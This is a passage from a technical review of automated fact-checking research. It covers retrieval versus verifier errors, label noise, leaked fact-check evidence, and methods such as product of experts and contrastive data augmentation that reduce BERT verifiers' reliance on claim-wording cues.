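Usmanova and colleagues treat the 49-point gap between scores with retrieved and gold evidence as proof that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model. The search is certainly responsible for the passages, but Claude may still have handled them correctly. The study's prompt template defines NEI as the verdict for evidence that is insufficient to decide, so NEI was the correct response if the three passages Claude received didn't settle a claim. That answer would nearly always be scored as wrong on AVeriTeC, because few of its claims carry the NEI label. Claude would then be in the same position as the honest verifier in the last row of the invented table.

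The 81.0% score without evidence also needs explaining, because a model that followed the prompt strictly would have answered NEI to almost every claim. Claude evidently answered from stored knowledge or from the wording of the claims, and it may have switched to judging the passages once it had some. In that case, the first two scores measure different tasks, and the difference between them is not a loss of ability.

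Alternatively, Claude may have treated irrelevant or partial passages as proof and given confident wrong verdicts. That would be a serious fault, especially in a model that could judge most of these claims correctly unaided.

The paper reports only accuracy and macro-F1 for this test, and these give only a weak hint that Claude abstained when given retrieved evidence. With either no evidence or gold evidence, Claude's accuracy was 12 to 16 points above its macro-F1, as expected from a model that does best on AVeriTeC's common labels. With retrieved evidence, the two scores were almost equal (38.1 and 36.6), so Claude probably lost accuracy mostly on claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". Abstaining on those claims would have this effect, but so would confusing the two labels.

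Three kinds of data would give a proper answer:

- **The verdicts Claude gave.** A table of verdicts against labels would show how many of the 39 errors were NEI.
- **A human judgement of the passages.** Someone has to read what Claude received for each claim and decide whether it settles the claim, without looking at the verdict.
- **The results claim by claim.** At least 27 claims went from right to wrong when the passages arrived. A change to NEI would mean something quite different from a change to the opposite verdict.

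With these, every outcome can be assigned to a stage.

| Do the passages settle the claim? | Verdict | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | Both stages worked, or the verifier used a shortcut |
| Yes | NEI | Verifier error: unjustified abstention |
| Yes | Opposite of the label | Verifier error or faulty label |
| No | NEI | Retrieval error: justified abstention |
| No | Matches a "supported" or "refuted" label | Retrieval error hidden by a shortcut or stored knowledge |
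| No | Opposite of the label | Errors at both stages |

Pavlíček and colleagues collected data of this kind for 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, using an openly available model with 9 billion parameters. They first made the search easy by limiting it to small collections built from the annotated evidence. A single search then returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered NEI to 34 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", even though the verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

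The verifier itself abstained in only 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, which automatic checks replaced with NEI. For example, when given the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, it correctly reasoned that the evidence refutes the claim but entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks found no supporting passage and changed the answer to NEI. On AVeriTeC these checks lowered accuracy by six points. A researcher who saw only the final answers would probably have blamed the search for the NEI answers.

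When the same system had to search the full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. So an error analysis from an easy search is weak evidence about the errors in a hard one. The 33 unjustified abstentions don't suggest that Claude's were also unjustified, because Claude's passages came from a poor keyword search.

### Searching again

If the first search fails, a system can try another. Usmanova and colleagues let Claude either give a verdict on the first passages or ask for a second search, which returned eight passages instead of three. This raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 38.1% to 47.6% (six more correct verdicts) but lowered it on ClimateCheck from 60.0% to 56.4% (two fewer). Neither change is large for samples of this size, and the gain on AVeriTeC may come from the extra passages rather than the decision to search again.

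Claude asked for a second search on only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims and got 33 claims wrong, so at least 17 of its wrong answers came after a single search. It is again unknown whether those answers were NEI or definite verdicts, but answering NEI without a second search would at least be a poor use of the option to search again.

Pavlíček and colleagues got similar results with more elaborate methods. One procedure prompts the model to identify which fact is missing, another generates a list of questions before searching, and a third lets the model choose its search tools. With the small collections, these procedures used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain in accuracy. With the full collections, they changed what the verifier read but didn't recover the lost accuracy. The verifier was a small model, and a stronger one with live web search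 may do better.

### Errors in the labels

Some apparent errors come from the dataset's labels rather than from retrieval or the verifier. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort 40 errors from across the four datasets into real errors, annotation mistakes and debatable cases. The models agreed on 72% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, and both classified 38% as annotation mistakes or debatable cases. In one debatable case, the claim was that a protein regulates inflammation, while the abstract used the word "modulates".

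The researchers therefore treat differences under about five points on these datasets as noise. This rule of thumb is sensible, but 40 errors are too few to establish a threshold, and the two reviewers come from the same company and may share blind spots. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used a safer procedure, in which software flagged suspicious examples and people then confirmed them. It corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate set, so they no longer counted as model errors.

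NEI labels are especially doubtful, because annotators can only report that they found no evidence. In *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models*, Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) re-examined 150 FEVER claims with this label. Their system searches DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and then the web if DBpedia doesn't have enough evidence. Two people and a language model judged whether the evidence was sufficient, and for more than 70% of the claims, at least one of the two people thought it was.

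The 70% figure is not an error rate for FEVER's NEI labels as a whole, because Kolli and colleagues drew the 150 claims from those for which their system had consistently found evidence. This left out the claims most likely to deserve the label. The system could also use the current web, whereas FEVER's annotators worked with the introductions of Wikipedia pages from June 2017, and a claim that is NEI for that source can be easy to settle with another. The count is also generous, since it needed only one of two people to say yes, and agreement among the study's annotators was only 0.385 on Fleiss's kappa.

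The study shows that a system that searches beyond a benchmark's own sources will lose points for evidence the benchmark doesn't recognise. The system reached 93.1% accuracy on supported and refuted claims but 70.2% when the test included NEI claims. Some of that drop must come from real errors, because the prompt for the web stage forbids NEI as an answer.

### When there is no counter-evidence to find

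For many false claims, the evidence a search is supposed to find doesn't exist. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Reliable sources would probably report this if it were true, but since it's false, nobody had any reason to write that vaccine production will not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by examining the reasoning behind it, which assumed that the vaccines use squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

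To see how common this is, the researchers read the fact-checks of 100 false or misleading claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that depended on images, scam websites and the like, and classified how the fact-checkers had refuted the rest.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning or source behind it doesn't support it | 35 | 46.7% |
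| Found evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 | 26.7% |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 | 6.7% |
| Relied entirely on expert statements | 1 | 1.3% |

Standard claim verification covers only the second row. In the first and third rows, which make up about two-thirds of the claims, the fact-checker had to know where the claim came from. For example, a tax law that doesn't mention spying on bank accounts helps refute a claim about such spying only once the fact-checker knows that the person who made the claim was relying on that law. A system that receives only the text of the claim lacks this information, and a better search engine won't supply it.

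The sample is small and covers claims that two American organisations chose to check, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Still, it is a reason to be careful with the phrase "retrieval error". If a verifier answers NEI to the shark claim because the sources don't address it, retrieval and verification may both have worked as designed.

### Leaked evidence

If little counter-evidence exists before a claim is fact-checked, a system that easily refutes the claim has probably found the fact-check. Glockner and colleagues looked for such leaks in MultiFC's search snippets. They flagged a snippet as leaked if its URL belonged to a known fact-checking site or its text contained words such as "hoax" or "Snopes". By this test, 69.7% of 16,244 misinformation claims had leaked evidence. URLs alone would have caught only 55.6%, because other sites repeat the verdicts. For example, one leak was a Pinterest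 page that called a story about a country singer's will fake news.

The researchers then checked the method by hand. Of 100 flagged claims, 97 had a leak, and so did 32 of 100 claims that the method had passed. These figures suggest that about 77% of claims have a leak. Of the 68 passed claims with no leak, only five had any evidence against them, so very little evidence is left for verification once the leaks are removed.

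The evidence-only BERT, which did much worse on PolitiFact without the leaks, was right 25.8% of the time with unleaked snippets. A claim-only BERT scored 28.8% on the same 2,103 claims, so the unleaked snippets were no more useful than the wording of the claim. This comparison may somewhat understate how useful the snippets are, because the evidence-only model was trained on data full of leaks and may never have learned to use anything else.

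The obvious remedy is to filter the search results. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet with words such as "debunk". Partly as a result, 667 claims had no evidence. Such filters also miss sites and phrases that nobody thought to include.

In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to filter retrieved evidence. Their dataset, CREDULE, contains 91,632 articles in three classes of about equal size: fact-checks, articles from credible outlets and articles from unreliable ones. The classifier labeled 79.5% of articles correctly from the title and 89.0% from the full text. Adding a published credibility rating for the website raised these figures to 91.5% and 94.4%.

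The text-only classifier labelled 98.5% of the evidence in the existing Liar-Plus dataset as fact-checks, which is correct, since that text comes from PolitiFact's own rulings. In VERITE, an existing set of captioned images with evidence from the web, the figure was 35.3%. The VERITE figure is only an estimate, because the classifier worked from titles and gets about a fifth of them wrong.

The filter may rely on a shortcut. About a third of the fact-checks in CREDULE come from one PolitiFact collection, so the classifier could learn the house style of a few sites. However, it recognised 95% of the fact-checks in another dataset, FACTIFY, which suggests that it learned something more general. It sorts articles by type without using the claim, so it would discard a harmless fact-check of some other claim and could keep an ordinary news report that repeats the verdict. Chrysidis and colleagues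 did not test how filtering affects a fact-checking system. They expect that removing leaked evidence will lower accuracy and that removing unreliable sources will partly restore it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) instead uses fact-checking articles as gold evidence, after GPT-4o-mini has deleted every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. This solves the shortage of evidence, but the fact-checker already knew the verdict when choosing what to include, so the remaining text may still hint at it. Training a classifier on the shortened articles without the claims would show how well the verdict can still be predicted from them.

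Even when fact-checks are excluded, evidence can date from after the answer was known. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, recovered publication dates for AVeriTeC's evidence and found that 18.8% of the items they could date reliably were newer than the claim. A language model's accuracy was 78.2% with only the earlier evidence and 84.4% with all of it. They attribute about half of the difference, 3.1 points, to hindsight. The rest arose because their date filter also removed items with no usable date, which left more than half of the claims in that test with no evidence. On QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about quantities, only 4.1% of the evidence was newer than the claim, and the effect was negligible.

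Evidence published after a claim is not always a leak. Glockner and colleagues accept a report from 30 March 2016 about a Coca-Cola campaign as evidence on a claim from 2 March, because it describes the same campaign and doesn't draw on the fact-check. They reject a report of a birth on 12 April as evidence on a claim that fact-checkers had refuted on 5 April, because the birth hadn't happened when the claim was checked.

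Whether a published fact-check counts as a leak also depends on what the system is for. False claims often return in new wording, so a tool for catching repeats should use earlier fact-checks. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) extracts the key evidence from 13,106 PolitiFact articles for this purpose, and reports that using this evidence raises macro-F1 by 10 to 20 points. That gain doesn't show how well the same system would do on a claim that nobody has checked yet.

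## Training classifiers to rely less on known cues

If a verifier relies on the wording of claims, its developer can change how it learns from the existing data or add data in which the wording doesn't predict the verdict. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2019 and 2023, mainly to make BERT rely less on the negation cues in FEVER. They usually report accuracy on FEVER's development set, where the cues still help, and on the symmetric set, where they don't.

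Below, "the 717 pairs" refers to the generated pairs in the first version of the symmetric set. These pairs contain no NEI claims, and the development scores reported with them also exclude NEI claims. Most of the verifiers were trained on data that included NEI claims, so they could still answer NEI, which is always wrong here.

### Giving more weight to claims that break the pattern

Schuster and colleagues kept FEVER's training claims as they were and changed how much each one counts. Claim *i* receives an extra weight α(i), which can't be negative. For a phrase *w* and a verdict *c*, the bias is

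b(w, c) = [sum of 1 + α(i) over claims with phrase w and verdict c] / [sum of 1 + α(i) over all claims with phrase w]

If all the extra weights are zero, this is simply the share of the phrase's claims that have the verdict. A program then looks for the weights that minimise

Σ_w max_c b(w, c) + λ‖α‖

The first term adds up the share of each phrase's most common verdict across all phrases. With three verdicts, that share can't fall below one third, the point at which the phrase predicts nothing. The second term is a constant times the overall size of the weights, which stops them from growing without limit. The verifier then trains as usual, except that each example's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is multiplied by 1 + α(i).

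Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 training claims contain "did not", of which 80 are refuted, 10 supported and 10 NEI. To even out the verdicts, each of the 20 exceptions would have to count eight times. Real claims contain many phrases at once, so the weights are a compromise. On FEVER, they still brought the refuted share close to the one third that an even split would give, from 0.83 to 0.35 for "did not" and from 0.90 to 0.33 for "yet to".

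This method needs no new data and works with any classifier. However, it makes training depend heavily on a small number of unusual claims. If one of them has the wrong label, that mistake also counts eight times.

BERT's accuracy on the 717 pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, while its accuracy on the development set fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM, an older network, gained 3.4 points on the pairs and lost 4.8 on the development set. Some loss is expected, because the cues that the weights remove help classifiers on the development set. The small size of BERT's gain is more surprising, because the weights had almost eliminated the correlation between the listed phrases and the labels. BERT was probably relying on other cues too, or failing on the rewritten evidence for reasons unrelated to the claim.

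### Training the verifier together with a claim-only model

Instead of listing phrases, a developer can let a claim-only model find the cues. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained a verifier this way with a technique called product of experts. During training, the two models' probabilities for each verdict are multiplied and rescaled to add up to 1:

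p(c) = p_claim(c) · p_verifier(c) / Σ_k p_claim(k) · p_verifier(k)

The verifier's loss is −log p(c) for the correct verdict. After training, the developer discards the claim-only model and uses the verifier alone.

The next table shows an invented example. A claim contains "did not", and the claim-only model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.8 and the other two verdicts 0.1 each. The verifier still gives each verdict a probability of one third. The last column is 1 minus the combined probability, which is how strongly training raises the verifier's score for the correct verdict.

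| Correct verdict | Combined probability | Loss without the claim-only model | Loss with it | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted (the cue is right) | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Supported (the cue is wrong) | 0.10 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Any, for a claim with no cue | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.67 |

When the cue is right, the loss is already small and the verifier learns little from the example, but the loss doubles when the cue is wrong. To raise the combined probability of the correct verdict to 0.9, the verifier has to assign that verdict a probability of only 0.53 in the first row but about 0.98 in the second, and it can't reach 0.98 by relying on the words "did not".

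Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried a simpler variant, debiased focal loss, which multiplies the verifier's ordinary loss by (1 − p_claim)², where p_claim is the claim-only model's probability for the correct verdict. In the example, the multiplier is 0.04 when the cue points to the correct verdict and 0.81 when it points to the wrong one. Some later papers call the version without the square "reweighting", but it is a different method from Schuster and colleagues' phrase weights.

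Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set from 56.5% to 66.3% without lowering accuracy on the development set (86.0% before, 86.5% after). The focal loss raised accuracy on the symmetric set to 64.0% but lowered it on the development set by about three points. Other researchers, also using a BERT-base verifier and what appears to be the same test set, got quite different gains from product of experts.

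| Experiment | Plain BERT | Product of experts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 56.5 | 66.3 | 9.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | 58.8 | 65.3 | 6.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, small network as the cue model | 58.3 | 59.9 | 1.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, cue models chosen by testing | 58.3 | 69.1 | 10.7 |

The second row comes from *CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021), and the last two from *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Zhao and colleagues asked how large the model that captures the cue should be. A model that is too small misses part of the cue, while one that is too large may also learn things the verifier needs, so the verifier is less likely to learn them.

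They compared a small network and five sizes of BERT, from tiny to base, as the cue model. For cues in the claim, they tested the verifiers on development examples that a claim-only BERT got wrong. A plain verifier scored 82.5% on these, a verifier trained with the small network 87.8%, and one trained with BERT-base 89.8%. For cues in the evidence, the verifier trained with BERT-tiny scored highest, at 96.0%, compared with 88.1% for the plain verifier.

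Zhao and colleagues conclude that different cues need cue models of different sizes. Their support for this is weak for cues in the evidence and better for cues in the claim. The average scores on the evidence test are all consistent with three runs on just 126 examples, so BERT-tiny's lead over the next larger model amounts to one or two verdicts. *Guide the Learner* (2023) reports much better results on the symmetric set when the cue model is a claim-only model than when it is a very small BERT.

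The 69.1% in the table comes from combining a claim-only and an evidence-only cue model. This verifier's accuracy on the development set also rose, from 86.1% to 93.3%, which is odd because relying less on cues should not add seven points on a set where those cues help. One possible explanation is that the verifier answered NEI less often, which would raise its score on every test set without NEI claims.

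### Subtracting the claim-only prediction at test time

*Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces CLEVER, a method that corrects a verifier's output at test time instead of changing how the verifier is trained. The verifier and a claim-only model are trained independently. CLEVER then subtracts the claim-only model's output from the verifier's and picks the verdict with the highest remaining score. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of the claim's wording and leave the effect of comparing the claim with the evidence.

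In one of their examples, the claim and the evidence list the same states that allow execution by electrocution, except that one text has Idaho where the other has Virginia. The correct verdict is "refuted".

| | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Claim-only model | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Difference | −0.09 | +0.09 |

The verifier alone would have been wrong, and the subtraction corrects it. But with two verdicts, CLEVER answers "supported" whenever the verifier gives "supported" a higher probability than the claim-only model does, and "refuted" whenever it gives a lower one. If the claim-only model gives "supported" 0.98 for a true claim and the verifier gives it 0.97, CLEVER therefore answers "refuted". The paper mentions a coefficient that could reduce the amount subtracted, but the numbers in its examples match full subtraction.

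This weakness would show up mainly on claims whose wording points to the right verdict, which are the majority in FEVER. Xu and colleagues give no score for the ordinary development set, but they report 90.2% on a set they call Hard, against 78.1% for plain BERT. Hard contains only the development claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. With two verdicts, a program could therefore score 100% by ignoring the evidence and reversing every answer that model gives. Their tests on claims with several pieces of evidence and on MultiFC use sets built the same way, so they have the same problem.

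The 717 pairs are a better test because a model that just reverses the claim-only verdict can get at most two thirds of them right. Two of every three pairs share a claim but have opposite labels, so the model must get one of those two wrong. CLEVER scored 84.7%, so it must be using the evidence. It also raised accuracy from 61.9% to 68.3% on adversarial claims, which competitors in a later FEVER shared task wrote to make FEVER-trained systems fail.

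*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, overstates that last result. It puts CLEVER's gain on adversarial claims at around 10 points for BERT, but the original table shows 6.4 points, a relative improvement of 10.35%. Papers on these methods report both absolute and relative gains, sometimes using a percent sign for both, so readers need to check which one is meant.

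### Adding contrastive pairs to the training data

The remaining methods add training examples that pair the same claim once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, so a classifier can't predict the verdict from the claim's wording alone.

For VitaminC, Schuster and colleagues found these pairs in Wikipedia's edit history. They collected about 200 million revisions of popular pages, the pages those linked to, every page in FEVER, and pages on COVID-19. A classifier picked out 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact, and annotators confirmed that 107,056 of them did. Where possible, other annotators then wrote two claims for each edit, one that only the old sentence supported and one that only the new sentence supported. For instance, when an editor updated Toyota's sales of Prius hybrids from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, one claim was that sales were below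 five million and the other was that they were above five million.

The annotators avoided copying exact phrases and values from the sentences, so that shared words would not become a cue for "supported". This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,180 pairs came from FEVER, where annotators rewrote the evidence sentences by hand to reverse the verdict.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ALBERT-base. The last column is the share of FEVER claims for which the verifier changed its verdict when contrasting evidence replaced the original evidence.

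| Training data | FEVER | Symmetric set | Adversarial claims | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.1 | 81.2 | 62.0 | 55.5 |
| FEVER and MultiNLI | 95.6 | 85.7 | 64.0 | 61.9 |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2 | 91.6 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| VitaminC | 74.6 | 90.2 | 71.4 | 84.1 |

More data can't explain the whole improvement, because adding the large MultiNLI dataset helped much less. In a separate experiment, Schuster and colleagues kept the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced FEVER pairs with VitaminC pairs. The verifier did better on the symmetric and adversarial sets as VitaminC's share grew.

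The gain on the symmetric set should still be given less weight, because a third of VitaminC comes from rewriting FEVER sentences by the same procedure that produced that set, so the verifier had been trained on the same kind of example. The seven-point gain on adversarial claims, which other people wrote for another purpose, is better evidence that it learned something general. The main drawback is the labour required, since annotators examined more than 300,000 edits and a team of 70 wrote and reviewed the claims.

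CrossAug makes contrastive pairs automatically. Lee and colleagues start with a supported claim from FEVER, such as one that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed over 30 days. A language model trained on pairs of true and false claims changes the filming time to less than 10 days. A program then finds the words that changed and makes the same replacement in the evidence. Pairing each claim with each version of the evidence gives four training pairs, two supported and two refuted. If more than three words changed, the program adds only the new claim paired with the original evidence, because longer replacements often produce nonsense.

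Most of the benefit came from the altered evidence. BERT scored 61.0% on the symmetric set with only the new claims, 67.1% with only the altered evidence, and 68.9% with everything. This makes sense because the altered evidence gives an existing claim a second, opposite verdict.

CrossAug also needs little original training data. On the symmetric set, BERT trained on 1% of FEVER (2,427 examples) plus the generated pairs beat BERT trained on all of FEVER without them. Product of experts gave little or no improvement with so few examples, probably because the claim-only model couldn't learn the cues reliably.

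### Comparing the methods on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues retrained several of these methods on BERT-base, and Xu and colleagues did the same with nearly identical settings. Both apparently tested on the 717 pairs. The important difference is that only Xu and colleagues removed the NEI claims from the training data.

| Method | Development set, NEI in training | 717 pairs, NEI in training | Gain | 717 pairs, no NEI in training | Gain |
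|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 86.2 | 58.8 | | 72.1 | |
| Reweighting | 85.6 | 61.9 | 3.1 | 73.4 | 1.3 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 65.3 | 6.5 | 76.4 | 4.3 |
| CrossAug | 85.3 | 68.9 | 10.1 | 78.9 | 6.8 |
| CLEVER | not tested | not tested | | 84.7 | 12.6 |

The methods rank in the same order in both experiments. But plain BERT scored 13 points higher when its training data had no NEI claims, a larger gain than any method achieved with those claims included. Many of its errors in the original setting were therefore probably NEI answers rather than verdicts based on the claim's wording. An NEI answer to a rewritten Wikipedia sentence is still wrong, but it is a different fault from relying on claim cues, and the fall from 86% to 58% on the symmetric set has usually been attributed to claim cues alone.

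The gains also shrink when the NEI class is removed, by about a third for CrossAug and product of experts and by more than half for reweighting. CrossAug adds only supported and refuted pairs, which by the published counts cuts the NEI share of the training data from about 41% to 26%. Part of its ten-point gain may come from this change in class balance.

On other test sets, CrossAug loses its lead. Lee and colleagues report these results with NEI claims in training:

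| Method | Adversarial claims | FM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 49.7 | 40.8 |
| Paraphrased claims added | 52.5 | 40.6 |
| Reweighting | 49.9 | 43.8 |
| Product of experts | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| CrossAug | 51.8 | 44.2 |

Paraphrasing the training claims did best on the adversarial set but added almost nothing on the symmetric one. Product of experts did best on FM2, the claims from the online game. CrossAug's training pairs have the same crossed structure as the symmetric set, so its score on that set overstates its general benefit. Averaged over all four test sets, CrossAug gained 3.7 points and product of experts 3.5, a difference too small to favor either.

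These scores are weak evidence of how much a current verifier would gain, because nearly all of them come from BERT-base, and larger models do better on the symmetric set without any special training. In the VitaminC experiments, replacing ALBERT-base with ALBERT-xlarge raised the FEVER-trained model's score from 81.2% to 87.1%. Researchers still use these training methods. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, the 2026 paper that trained a hypothesis-only model, applies one of them to sentence pairs.

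### Fine-tuning on a few hundred symmetric pairs

The second version of the symmetric set has 708 development pairs, which can serve as training data. Thorne and Vlachos trained verifiers on FEVER and then fine-tuned them on these pairs. This fine-tuning can make a verifier forget what it learned from FEVER, especially because the pairs include no NEI examples.

To limit forgetting, they used elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change the parameters that matter most for the original task. The loss during fine-tuning is

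L(θ) = L_FT(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_FT is the ordinary loss on the symmetric pairs, θ_i is a parameter's current value, and θ_i* is its value after training on FEVER. F_i, the parameter's Fisher information, estimates how sharply the model's predictions on FEVER respond to a change in that parameter. Thorne and Vlachos approximate it by squaring the gradients on a sample of FEVER examples. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one parameter's F_i is a hundred times another's, moving it by the same amount adds a hundred times as much to the penalty, so fine-tuning mostly changes parameters that have little effect on the FEVER predictions. Setting every F_i to 1 gives the standard L2 penalty, which protects all parameters equally.

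The researchers tested on FEVER, this time including NEI claims, and on the other 712 symmetric pairs.

| Training | BERT: FEVER | BERT: symmetric | RoBERTa: FEVER | RoBERTa: symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| FEVER and symmetric pairs mixed together | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuning afterwards | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuning with L2 | 79.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
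| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

For BERT, elastic weight consolidation reduced the drop on FEVER from eight points to under five, but it also reduced the twelve-point gain by two points. Thorne and Vlachos also found that combining it with product of experts worked better than product of experts alone.

They describe mixing the pairs into the FEVER data as only a modest improvement. That is fair for BERT but understates the result for RoBERTa, which gained almost nine points on the symmetric pairs and lost nothing on FEVER. Mixing in the pairs is the simplest option, and it may be the best one for a stronger model.

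The symmetric scores in this table measure something different from the earlier ones, because the pairs for fine-tuning and testing come from one small set, which the same researchers wrote in the same way. A verifier can learn patterns specific to that set, such as abrupt reversals of well-known facts, as well as learning to use evidence in general. Separating the two effects would require a test set from another source. However, the fine-tuned BERT scored above 75%, the most that a model could get on complete groups of four without comparing the claim with the evidence.

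Choosing settings on the test data has a similar effect, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but often doesn't follow from it. HANS has no development set, and an earlier group had selected its models on the test pairs. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did the same for a fair comparison, the score of their focal loss rose from 69.3% to 72.0%. The 717 pairs have no development set either, and a gain of that size on them would nearly match the whole benefit of reweighting.

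### Cues that nobody has identified

Reweighting by phrase requires suspecting that phrases are the problem, and product of experts requires knowing which part of the input holds the cue. Researchers knew this about FEVER from earlier studies, but they may not know it about a new dataset. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is hard to get in real applications.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, proposed a way around this, based on the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. To test this, they added a code number to 30% of the examples in MultiNLI, and the number usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT got nearly all test examples right when the number matched the label and nearly all wrong when it didn't. A copy of the verifier trained on a small sample of the data should therefore rely mostly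 on cues, and it can replace the claim-only model in product of experts or a similar method.

Such a model will also reduce the weight of some examples that are merely easy. To avoid losing these examples, Utama and colleagues gradually weaken the model's influence during training, but the verifier may then start relying on the cues again late in training.

In the paper's experiments on FEVER's symmetric set, plain BERT scored 63.1% and the versions trained without knowledge of the cue scored slightly higher, at 65.3% to 66.1%. The paper compares these results with 66.2% for product of experts with a known cue, but that figure appears to come from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, whose plain BERT scored 56.5%. The two baselines are so far apart that the test sets are probably different versions, so the comparison doesn't show that training without knowledge of the cue works nearly as well.

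*IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of briefly trained model to help generate new data. The model scores each training example by how easily it can predict the label, and a text generator learns to write examples with low scores. Adding about 364,000 of these to FEVER raised BERT's accuracy from 56.5% to 70.0% on the first symmetric set, from 63.8% to 72.6% on the second, and from 87.1% to 89.6% on the development set. When the target was always the lowest scores, the generator kept producing a sentence followed by its negation with "not", so Wang and colleagues had to vary the target to keep the new data from having its own cue.

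A method can remove the cue it targets but leave others. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues showed this on MultiNLI, using both a set of test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong and HANS, which tests for reliance on words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

| Cue targeted in training | Examples without wording cues | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Wording of the second sentence | 79.2 | 60.4 |
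| Shared words and sentence structure | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Both | 78.6 | 68.0 |

Training against wording cues did not improve results on HANS, and training against word overlap barely improved them on the wording test. Using both cue models improved results on both tests. In claim verification, the likely equivalent of correcting only one cue is a verifier that no longer relies on "did not" but still answers "supported" whenever the evidence repeats the claim's words. Methods aimed at claim wording also would not correct a verifier that treats short evidence as insufficient. Correcting that requires varied NEI examples in training.

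Reducing a classifier's reliance on cues is even harder when claims need several pieces of evidence. *Causal Walk* (2024) argues that the cues in these claims are too complicated for reweighting to detect, and that it is hard for programs like CrossAug to generate sound examples with several pieces of evidence. Changing a word in one passage may make it contradict another.

A debiased verifier may also keep the cue in its internal representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained simple classifiers to detect from these representations whether, for example, a claim contains a negative word or a sentence pair shares all its words. The more strongly a method had pushed a model away from a cue, the easier the cue was to detect. A cue can be detectable without driving the verdict, since a verifier has to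 represent "not" to process a claim correctly, and learning to correct for a cue may make its representation clearer. But the methods change how the model uses the cue without erasing it, so later fine-tuning on ordinary data could bring the shortcut back.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* lists 38 ways of altering claims to cause verification errors but finds only three defence strategies, which together address ten of them.

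## Testing whether language models need the evidence they are given

BERT and RoBERTa learned FEVER's wording cues from many thousands of labelled claims. Large language models usually judge claims from a prompt, without that training. Their good scores without evidence, such as Claude Opus 4.8's on AVeriTeC in the test by Usmanova and colleagues, therefore probably have another cause.

### What a claim-only score measures

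The model may have learned the facts in training, such as which American county has the most people. It may also have memorised the verdict, because its training text probably included fact-checking articles and copies of the benchmarks. Or it may rely on the claim's wording. About 68% of the AVeriTeC claims labelled either supported or refuted are refuted, so a model that rejected anything that sounds like a rumour would often be right.

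Stored knowledge also helps a model judge new claims about the same facts, but a memorised verdict is useless for claims that nobody has checked yet.

Testing a model older than the benchmark would rule out memorised verdicts, but *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) points out that no instruction-tuned models existed before the established fact-checking datasets were released. Newer datasets also predate the training cut-offs of the models in that study. The study therefore reports each model's score without evidence as a baseline, which is useful but does not separate the three causes.

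Changing the claims can separate them. The table shows what should still help a model that receives no evidence.

| Cause of the right verdict | New claim about old facts | Claim about a later event | Old claim with invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | Helps | Mostly useless | Mostly useless |
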